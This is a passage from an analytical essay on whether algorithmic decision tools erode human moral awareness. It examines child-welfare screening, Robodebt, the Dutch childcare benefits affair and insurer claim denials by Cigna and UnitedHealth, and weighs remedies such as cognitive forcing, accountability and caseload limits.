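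The order of the work may have helped workers keep the family in mind. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that call screeners gathered information, assessed the child's safety and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners taking the score into account when they made the recommendation, so practice may have varied. Either way, screeners had often spoken to someone who knew the child, whereas the benefits officer sees the score first and may never hear from anyone who knows the family.

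Supervisors also had some time to think. The two whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. They knew researchers were watching, and people thinking aloud for a visitor may be more careful than usual.

Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had let the tool decide alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, it was 9 points. In a GroupLens post of the same title (2022), one of the researchers describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs.

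The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. The team later reanalysed the data, and the exact figures deserve some caution. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since Cheng and colleagues accept that a difference in children's needs could justify a difference in investigations. According to the post, workers reduced the disparity whether or not they intended to. The worker who dismissed the prison record was probably trying to judge the parents accurately and may not have been thinking about racial justice.

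New workers may behave differently from those who learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less-experienced hotline workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This fits the theory of moral deskilling, but newcomers may also have sensibly relied on a tool that drew on more knowledge than they had. Senior workers were far more likely to screen in reports even when the scores were the same, so the two groups may also have differed in caution. To detect deskilling, researchers would need to follow the newcomers for several years and test them without the score.

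### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt benefits scheme removed much of the kind of human judgment that protected some families in Allegheny County. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

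Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme could count her as earning that average while she was on benefits, even though she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the money.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes was struck by how little thought officials had given to its effect on people receiving benefits. Much of the report concerns people who had received clear warnings, so a loss of moral awareness may not fully explain their conduct.

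In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved the following year did not disclose that advice. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The officials who left that advice in draft probably understood it. Withholding or shelving legal advice in this way is concealment or blame avoidance, and describing the affected families more vividly on screen would do little to prevent it.

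Staff who dealt with the debts objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017, explaining that it was pursuing people for money they might not owe. Senior staff responded to her concerns, but the scheme continued, and she had no power to stop it. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled the same year that an average didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its general practice, and the tribunal didn't publish his decisions. The government did not renew his appointment when it expired.

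Managers and ministers presented averaging as an established practice and the first letters as requests to clarify information. This was partly true, because officials had used averages before, but they had done more of the checking themselves. The description drew attention away from the main change, that people now had to disprove debts no official had properly investigated. Some managers may have come to believe the description, and others may have found it useful. The Commission's evidence about what the most senior managers had been told makes it hard to accept that they were merely inattentive.

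Robodebt is weak evidence that system outputs cause moral distancing in the people who use them. The government wanted savings, and some officials may have noticed harm but put meeting a target first. In much of the scheme, no official was deciding whether to confirm an individual debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials, by contrast, caused much of the harm by applying a rule. Parents received an allowance towards childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they also stopped paying the parents who used it, without properly investigating each family.

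A parliamentary committee investigated the affair and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month.

An official who demanded the full €10,000 could say that the law left her no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed for years, until it changed its interpretation in 2019. In Bandura's terms, she could have displaced responsibility onto the law. But she might also have hated the result and believed, with good reason, that she had no authority to reduce the debt.

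In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in a memo that officials had treated a group of parents unlawfully and recommended compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice, but they could no longer say that nobody had pointed out the problem. The memo became public only years later, and in 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

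A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in 2024. The title could describe officials who never see the people affected, which would suggest ethical fading, but it could also describe officials who see them and follow orders, or managers who ignore those who speak up. Inquiries are good at establishing who received a memo and what happened next, but much less able to establish what an official noticed when she stopped a family's payments, because most witnesses testify years later and have reputations to protect.

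One part of the affair did resemble the benefits office. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used nationality as a risk factor, and that officials checked high-scoring applications without being told why the scores were high. An official might have assumed that the family had done something wrong, checked more carefully because she had no explanation, or resented the extra work. Comparing her notes on those files with her notes on randomly chosen ones could have shown whether the score changed what she noticed.

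## Evidence from medicine, insurance, personnel management, law and accounting

Outside government, the benefits officer's closest counterpart may be a doctor employed by a health insurer to confirm that the company won't pay for someone's treatment. Reporters and lawyers have uncovered a good deal about how these doctors work. Their evidence is strongest on how quickly the doctors decide and what their employers reward, and much weaker on what the doctors notice.

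### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna lists the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match the list, software flags it for denial, and a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial. Former employees said that medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

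According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. At the average pace, the denials would have taken her about 40 hours. At six minutes each, roughly what child protection supervisors in Allegheny County spent on a decision, they would have taken 12,100 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Even a conscientious doctor could not have thought about each patient with that workload.

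Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they decide who pays and don't deny anyone care. The company didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. The counts come from a Cigna spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors said the counts represented denials.

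Cigna saved money partly by skipping the usual review, in which a nurse screens a claim before a medical director examines it. Processing a denial that way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the team that developed PxDx, said the system let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that patients could still appeal.

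Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary. Someone had apparently looked at his records by the time of the first appeal and still decided poorly, so reading a patient's records doesn't guarantee good judgment.

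Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, a medical director who signs 60,000 denials in a month would prompt about 3,000 appeals, but she might hear about few of them if other doctors handle them, as happened in van Terheyden's case. Medical directors did receive a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Habituation seems likely under these conditions, because a director repeats the same act thousands of times and rarely learns that she has made a mistake.

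We can't tell from the doctors' own words whether they lost moral awareness. "Click and submit" makes the work sound clerical, but the speaker was explaining the system to a reporter and may have chosen the phrase because it sounded damning. Two former Cigna doctors said that the system was unfair to patients and that the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender. They had noticed a problem, but we don't know whether they noticed it while signing or only after they left. Former employees who talk to journalists may also have been more troubled than the colleagues who stayed.

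In 2014, Cigna's managers considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year of claims that Cigna had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. In a presentation, they acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and could increase patients' costs. The company added the test. The managers used a business term for the effect on sick people of receiving unexpected bills, but they also listed the cost to patients, so they hadn't lost sight of the harm entirely. They seem to have described it in a way that made it easy to compare with the savings.

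ProPublica reported that a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those refusals are a different kind of decision from PxDx denials, so the success rate doesn't show how many PxDx denials were wrong. Cigna also faces a lawsuit in California over automated denials. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million plan members. Their claim that the denials were unlawful remains an allegation.

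### Who decides when rehabilitation ends

UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that its subsidiary naviHealth built. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs' central allegation is that the companies used it to deny coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

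The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealthcare denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that only medical directors make them, using Medicare's criteria. It says its staff use the tool to suggest what care a patient should receive and to help families plan the next step.

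The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of denials. If both figures are right, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18, and nobody re-examined the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unappealed denials could be much lower than 90%. It could also be high, because people who are old, ill or without family may be unable to appeal however strong their case is.

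HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports, citing naviHealth's internal documents, that the company set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If accurate, this matters more for moral distancing than the tool's error rate. Suppose the target applied to the total for all of an employee's patients, and she had 50 patients with an average projected stay of 20 days. The projections would total 1,000 days, and she could exceed them by only ten. Giving one frail man an extra week would use seven of those ten days. She could know exactly why he needed the week and still recommend against it to protect her job, which would be blame avoidance rather than lost awareness.

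The court has narrowed the case but not decided it. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced most of the plaintiffs' arguments, but he let claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith continue. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to what had happened to the named plaintiffs.

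In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action. By August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the rule that courts shouldn't second-guess insurance prices that regulators have accepted. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that the company could have raised this defence months earlier.

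Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would reveal little about what the clinicians noticed. The court has to decide whether people made the decisions, as the contract promised. A medical director could have signed every denial, as Cigna's did, without considering any of the patients. The records could still help researchers if they show how long reviewers spent on each case and how often reviewers departed from the projection.

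### Doctors who meet the patient

A hospital doctor who plans a discharge has usually examined the patient, so it should be harder for her to forget him than for a medical director who never opens his file. But she may still defer to a tool. The studies of health professionals by Lee and Tok and of pathology experts by Rosbach and others measured accuracy and reliance, so they don't show whether the clinicians felt less responsible or thought less about their patients. Pathologists also tend to work from tissue samples and may never meet the person whose tumour they assess.

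A conscientious doctor might defer to a program because disagreeing with it looks presumptuous. Rogers and Bell quote Federico Cabitza, who has written about machine learning in medicine. He imagines a program that is right almost 98 times out of 100 and writes that contradicting it "could seem a sign of obstinacy, arrogance, or presumption".

But the program's overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right when a competent doctor objects. Suppose it makes recommendations for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20. A doctor spots 15 of those mistakes and wrongly objects to 15 of the 980 correct recommendations, so she is right in half of her 30 objections. A colleague who tells her that she has a 2% chance of being right is mistakenly using the program's overall error rate.

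The 98% also covers only what the program predicts. A program may correctly predict that a man will be able to walk across a room by Friday, but his doctor still has to ask whether anyone will be at home to help him if he falls. Researchers could compare how many doctors mention his situation at home when they are given a recommendation and when they are not.

### Choosing whom to dismiss

Managers have a motive to let a machine decide whom to dismiss, since few people enjoy taking away someone's job. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people hand over dismissals to a machine more readily than promotions. The 288 participants were young professionals and graduate students in Germany, with an average age of 28, recruited through university mailing lists and online career networks.

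Participants imagined being the chief information officer of a large company. They predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants, using eight facts about each. Some participants read that the company would promote engineers who scored above an unknown threshold, and the others read that it would dismiss engineers who scored below one. Before starting, participants chose whether to use their own predictions or an algorithm's. Better predictions improved their chance of winning a gift voucher.

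Maasland and Weißmüller also gave some participants ten practice rounds, in which they could compare the algorithm's predictions with the engineers' supposed real scores.

| Decision | Chose the algorithm without practice rounds | Chose the algorithm after practice rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissal | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Overall, 25% of participants delegated dismissals and 21% delegated promotions, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 percentage points less delegation for dismissals to 14 points more, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The paper's regression tables contradict one another about the direction of the difference, so the raw counts are a safer guide.

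Seeing the algorithm make mistakes had a larger effect. About 30% of participants who had no practice rounds chose the algorithm, compared with 15% of those who did. Its average error was 20.0 points and the participants' was 20.7, so they had little reason to think they would do better. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighed any wish to pass on the blame.

Participants who trusted the algorithm's forecasts more than human ones did seem more willing to delegate dismissals than promotions. Without practice rounds, 68% of them delegated dismissals and 48% delegated promotions, and after practice rounds the figures were 47% and 23%. Perhaps people need to trust a tool before they can use it as an excuse. But these groups were small, and participants rated their confidence only after choosing, so some may have reported trusting the algorithm because they had just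 relied on it.

The experiment may also have given participants too little blame to avoid. They only predicted scores, and a threshold that somebody else had set determined which engineers lost their jobs. Participants didn't have to tell the engineers or answer their questions, whereas a working manager may know the employee's children and have to explain the decision face to face. The experiment measured delegation and confidence, but not whether participants felt responsible or what they thought would happen to the engineers.

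Employees may also not accept the excuse when a manager blames the software. Maasland and Weißmüller cite experiments by Newman, Fast and Harmon in which people considered promotions and layoffs less fair when an algorithm decided them. Managers who expect that reaction may prefer to say they made the decision themselves, even when they followed the software's recommendation.

### How automation could strain a lawyer's ethics

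Rogers and Bell argue that automated systems can strain each component of Rest's model for lawyers, even though lawyers usually know their clients and answer personally for their work, both of which should protect against moral distancing. Their argument is conceptual and draws on professional rules and earlier research into law firms.

Awareness may suffer, on their account, when lawyers assume software is neutral, follow its script or see only one part of a divided task. Even a lawyer who looks for faults may miss them, because the companies that sell legal software are unlikely to explain its flaws and she may not be able to evaluate its output herself.

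These problems could combine in software that reviews contracts. Some programs pick out only the clauses that differ from a standard form. A lawyer who reads only those clauses might miss that a standard penalty for late payment would ruin a client whose income is seasonal. The designer who decided what to highlight would never have heard of the client, and the lawyer, who knew about his income, would not have read the clause.

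A lawyer who does notice a problem must then judge what her duties require, and Rogers and Bell find the rules unclear. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers have been expected since 2012 to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, but the rules do not define how much they must understand. A lawyer might also have a duty to use software when it does a task better. Studies suggest that computer-assisted review of the documents in a large lawsuit is faster and more accurate than human review. But if the software misclassifies a confidential document as one the other side may see, the lawyer is still responsible for the disclosure.

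Lawyers may lose motivation because they feel that this responsibility is unfair. The firm often chooses the tool, clients demand the savings, and the developers profit without having to follow lawyers' professional rules. Rogers and Bell worry that lawyers will stop seeing their ethical duties as a fair exchange for the privileges of their profession. Such a lawyer may know that the software could harm a client, and resent being the one who has to deal with it. This differs from moral distancing as a loss of awareness, although either could lead a lawyer to leave a contract unread.

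Taking action is difficult too. A lawyer can ask for the client's informed consent, but she can't explain an output that she doesn't understand. She can supervise the software as if it were a junior colleague, but she can't question it about its reasoning in the same way, and checking everything may take as much time as the software saved. She can also try to exclude the software's work from her contract with the client, but Rogers and Bell doubt that this would always succeed. In an Australian case about loan agreements and mortgages, the court held that a solicitor's duty included finding out how much risk his client wanted to take, as well as preparing the documents.

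Limiting the contract this way would be a deliberate attempt to avoid responsibility, so it is poor evidence of lost awareness. It could still cause distancing later, because a lawyer who has formally excluded a task from her work has less reason to look at it, and after a few years she might no longer think about what it involves.

Rogers and Bell's argument overlaps with behavioural legal ethics, which emphasises the lawyer's situation, such as pressure from colleagues, more than her character. On this view, the same lawyer might notice a client's difficulty in a small practice but miss it in a large firm where ten people and a program each handle part of the file. Rogers and Bell use Rest's model to describe what the lawyer must be able to do, and research on her surroundings to explain why she may fail to do it.

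The point about divided work is based on research by Parker and others into large firms, but Rogers and Bell only infer that automation will make the problem worse. Software could also gather scattered information and show a lawyer more of the case than she saw before. The argument would have direct support if lawyers who saw only a contract's unusual clauses mentioned the client's seasonal income less often than lawyers who saw the whole contract.

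### What finance professionals worry about

Accountants and financial advisers have discussed similar risks, though mostly in terms of honesty with clients and the quality of their work. *AI Monitor*, from the professional bodies ACCA (accountancy) and CISI (financial services), reports on six roundtables in Asia-Pacific, Africa, the United Kingdom and South Asia. Participants identified the ethical threats in each of three fictional cases.

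In the first case, an auditor named Ethan secretly writes a program that does his routine checks. He works about ten hours a week but bills clients for full-time work. Participants objected to the false billing and to records so sparse that an independent reviewer might not be able to reach the same conclusion. They also worried that staff would hide their use of AI if firms had no clear policy, and one said that "secrecy comes with fear and culture."

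Ethan feels conflicted about what he is doing, so he hasn't lost moral awareness. He is more like the people who cheated through a machine in the die-roll experiments than like the benefits officer. The summary of the discussion is better evidence of moral distance, because it lists billing, documentation, legal exposure and workplace culture as the main concerns but doesn't mention the investors or employees who could lose money if a faulty audit hid a company's problems.

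Participants paid more attention to the people affected in the second case, in which an opaque tool rates employees and its ratings determine much of their bonuses. They discussed appeals and fairness between different jobs, and suggested interim payments to ease financial stress if the company delayed bonuses while it tested the tool. This may be because the case included employees who complained, whereas the audit case had no identifiable victim. But the roundtables weren't an experiment, and the cases differed in many other ways.

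The third case concerned a tax adviser whose system removed clients' names from their financial data and shared the data with another company. Participants pointed out that patterns in the data could still reveal who the clients were, and one said that "anonymisation does not equal confidentiality". Someone who saw privacy as a technical matter might have found the removal of names reassuring.

ACCA and CISI also warn that a tool can promote one kind of fairness at the expense of another. For example, a model that copies past appraisals will be consistent with them but may repeat their bias. A professional who doesn't know which kind of fairness the tool promotes could present a biased result as neutral. Her mistake would come from not understanding the tool rather than from inattention to the employees it rates.

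The roundtables can't measure how often finance professionals notice such problems at work, because the organisers asked participants to look for them. Participants were also commenting on other people's conduct, with no deadline or bonus at stake. ACCA and CISI recommend more training in AI, but they have an interest in that conclusion because they offer a certificate in ethical AI. They report that only about a third of finance staff who use AI are supported by ethical policies and training from their organisation. That figure doesn't show whether such support changes what an auditor notices.

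### Volume, contact and liability

Cigna's medical directors worked under the conditions most likely to produce moral distancing. They handled tens of thousands of claims a month, never met the patients and, according to former employees, didn't see their files. A lawyer may spend months on one client's case and speak to him every week, so she can weigh an automated draft against everything else she knows about him. Hospital doctors meet their patients but may see many in a shift. Contact with the people affected varies even more among personnel managers, since one may dismiss a colleague of ten years while another rejects hundreds of applicants from a ranked list. Auditors often know the client's finance staff well but not the shareholders who rely on the accounts.

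Personal liability follows a different pattern. Lawyers remain individually responsible for work they do with automated tools, and accountants can face fines or prison for serious ethical failures. The lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict are against the insurers, so their medical directors are at less risk than the companies. A treating doctor, by contrast, may have to defend her decision to the patient, her hospital and a court.

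Liability could make a professional more attentive, or just more careful to protect herself. A lawyer who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to read the whole contract. But if courts came to treat approved software as the normal standard of care, she would have a reason to follow it even when she thought it was wrong for her client. Kentucky's judges may have reacted to their recommendation in this way. A professional facing high liability could therefore have strong moral awareness and still defer frequently.

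These comparisons also mix many influences. Lawyers and medical directors differ in training, pay and loyalties as well as in caseload, and someone who didn't want to deal with patients may have chosen to work for an insurer. A comparison within one profession would be more informative. An insurer could randomly select a few hundred flagged claims, have its medical directors open those files before deciding, and compare their decisions with those on similar claims that they signed in batches. If they denied as many claims after reading the files, not having seen the file would be a less convincing explanation for the denials. They might have had good medical reasons, or they might have been influenced by the scorecard.

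## What restores ethical attention, and what it costs

A benefits office that wanted its officers to keep thinking about the families affected by their decisions could change the wording on the screen, the order of the information, the officers' duties or the number of files they handle. The right choice depends on whether officers have stopped thinking about the families, trust the tool too much or want to avoid blame. Most tests of these remedies measured whether people made fewer mistakes or relied less on a tool, which is weak evidence about moral awareness.

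| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that names the act and its effect | Changed decision frame, euphemism | Cheating, and people's ratings of their own honesty |
| The user's own judgment before the output | Too much trust | Accuracy and reliance |
| Written reasons | Too much trust, displaced responsibility | Errors, when people expected to justify their performance |
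| Personal accountability | Diffused responsibility, blame avoidance | Errors and checking |
| A forced pause | Habit, too much trust | Accuracy and reliance |
| Information about the person affected | Disregarded consequences | Lying in a money game, after a prompt to consider the recipient |
| A cap on cases per reviewer | Time pressure, habituation | Unethical choices with and without enough time, but not caps themselves |

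The best evidence for plain wording is the relabelled slider, which reduced cheating even though the settings did the same things. The most direct evidence on awareness comes from the entrepreneurial teams, which noticed more of the ethical issues in a decision when researchers planted someone to raise them. A benefits office could similarly ask one officer at each weekly meeting to argue the families' side of a few files. Adding a second person without assigning them to argue that side may achieve little. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as individuals to follow a computer's wrong instructions.

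### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using answers from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

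Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced a forcing function, which made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who worked without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

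Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably lowered accuracy a little when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from the averages. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. An office might accept it if it considers wrongly stopping a family's income much worse than paying an irregular claim.

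Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three versions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to asking for the officer's own view first. It also didn't measure whether anyone thought about the person who would eat the meal. An officer who first has to answer "Is this claim irregular?" might catch more faulty scores but still ignore the family's rent. Asking her "What should happen to this family's payment?" seems more likely to make her consider the rent.

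Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers report that forcing can worsen automation bias. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who start to dismiss warnings when they see them too often.

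Requiring more effort from people doesn't always help. In two experiments with 264 and 210 participants, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but a full explanation worked better still. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. "No payslip on file for March" is therefore a more useful explanation than a list of 40 weighted factors, because the officer can check it in seconds.

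### Answering for the decision

Accountability can make people more careful, depending on what they have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the flight simulation that Cummings cites. Accountability helped when students expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An office that holds officers accountable for the number of files they close can't expect the same benefit.

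Professionals may respond less to demands for accountability. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making some airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Most pilots probably already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report one. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

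None of these experiments measured moral awareness. A pilot who checks an instrument more often may be thinking about the passengers or about the inquiry that would follow a crash.

Requiring written reasons is a mild form of accountability, and people can easily comply without thinking. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation with two words, and a benefits officer would soon find a phrase that her manager never questions. She could also ask a language model to write the reason, and it would then not show what she had considered. Reasons are more useful if someone reads a random sample of them and discusses them with the officer. Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes it easier to agree with the tool than to reject its recommendation.

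### The officer's screen, line by line

A benefits office could apply several of these remedies by rewriting the screen. The details below are invented.

| Present screen | Rewritten screen |
|---|---|
| Case 40217 | Family of three. No other income on file. Rent due in nine days. |
| No question before the score | What do you think should happen to this payment? |
| Risk score: 0.83 | Of 100 claims with this score, about 83 contain an irregularity and 17 do not. It may be fraud, a mistake or a missing document. |
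| No explanation | Main reason for the score: no payslip on file for March. |
| Recommended action: suspend payment | You can continue the payment, phone the family, ask a colleague or stop the payment. |
| Confirm / Override | I will continue this family's income / I need more information / I will stop this family's income on Friday |
| Reason for override (required) | Reason for your decision (required for every choice) |
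| Files closed today: 23 | Later checks found that 6 of your last 50 suspensions were wrong. |

The officer reads about the family and records her own view before she sees the score, much as many call screeners in Allegheny County gathered information before they ran the tool. She then learns from the explanation what to check, and the list of options reminds her that a phone call might settle the matter. The wording on the button describes her act without implying which choice is right. Wording such as "Will you make these children homeless?" would be worse, because it would push her to keep paying even a person who was collecting money under a false name.

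She learns from the last line about mistakes she would otherwise never hear of. The office would have to recheck a random sample of suspensions to produce it. Appeals wouldn't be enough, because many people with good cases never appeal.

Nobody has tested this screen. Even if it worked in the first week, after 2,000 files the officer might read "this family's income" as automatically as she once read "recommended action". The office should compare it with the old screen again after a year. It should also test a few of the changes separately, because moving the line about the rent may provide most of the benefit while the other changes only slow people down.

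### What six minutes a file would cost

The rewritten screen achieves little if the officer has ten seconds to read it, and Cigna's doctors averaged even less, at 1.2 seconds. Suppose the tool flags 6,000 claims a month, and an officer has 120 hours a month for reviews (six hours a day for 20 working days).

Reviewing the claims at ten seconds each takes about 17 hours, or a seventh of one officer's monthly hours. At six minutes each, it takes 600 hours, so the office needs five officers, each reviewing at most 60 claims a day. If an officer costs €5,000 a month, the longer reviews cost about €24,300 more a month, or roughly €4 more per claim.

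Now suppose that 17% of the flagged claims, or 1,020, are blameless. If officers spot 5% of these in ten-second reviews and 40% in six-minute reviews, the longer reviews save 357 more families a month from a wrongful suspension. But officers who take longer may also be persuaded to accept some irregular claims. If they let through an extra 2% of the other 4,980, or about 100 claims, the office loses another €30,000 at €300 per claim. The total cost is then €54,300, or about €152 for each family spared.

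That looks like good value if a wrongful suspension costs a family its rent. But if the longer reviews catch only 10% of the blameless claims, they spare 51 more families at a cost of about €1,065 each. The case for hiring four more officers depends heavily on how many blameless claims the longer reviews catch, which the office could estimate from a trial with a few hundred files.

An office that can't afford five officers could instead raise the cut-off, so that one officer reviews 1,200 claims properly and the other 4,800 families keep their payments. It could also cap each officer's caseload and let the remaining claims wait. Continuing payments during the wait would cost public money. If payments stop, the cap, which was meant to protect families, could leave thousands of them without income before anyone has reviewed their claims.

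The evidence for caseload caps is indirect. Kern and Chugh found that giving people enough time removed one cause of unethical choices, but their participants weren't reviewing files. Time also doesn't guarantee attention, since an officer can leave a file open for six minutes while answering email.

### Training people to notice

Ethics courses usually present a case and ask what the person in it should do. The benefits officer might answer well because someone has already told her that the case raises an ethical question. At work, nobody tells her this, and if she sees only a score to confirm, she has no reason to apply what she learned.

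Training about the tools has a similar limit. Skitka and her colleagues found that warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems the computer hadn't flagged. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked on fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't stop the wrong advice from affecting their reasoning.

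*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that self-awareness isn't enough to reduce bias in experts who give psychiatric evidence in court, and that they need structured procedures. Training may still work if it gives people practice in noticing. An office could mix ordinary files with a few in which a second-page detail changes the ethical picture, ask officers what stands out, and count how many mention the detail. The count would at least measure the ability the training is meant to improve.

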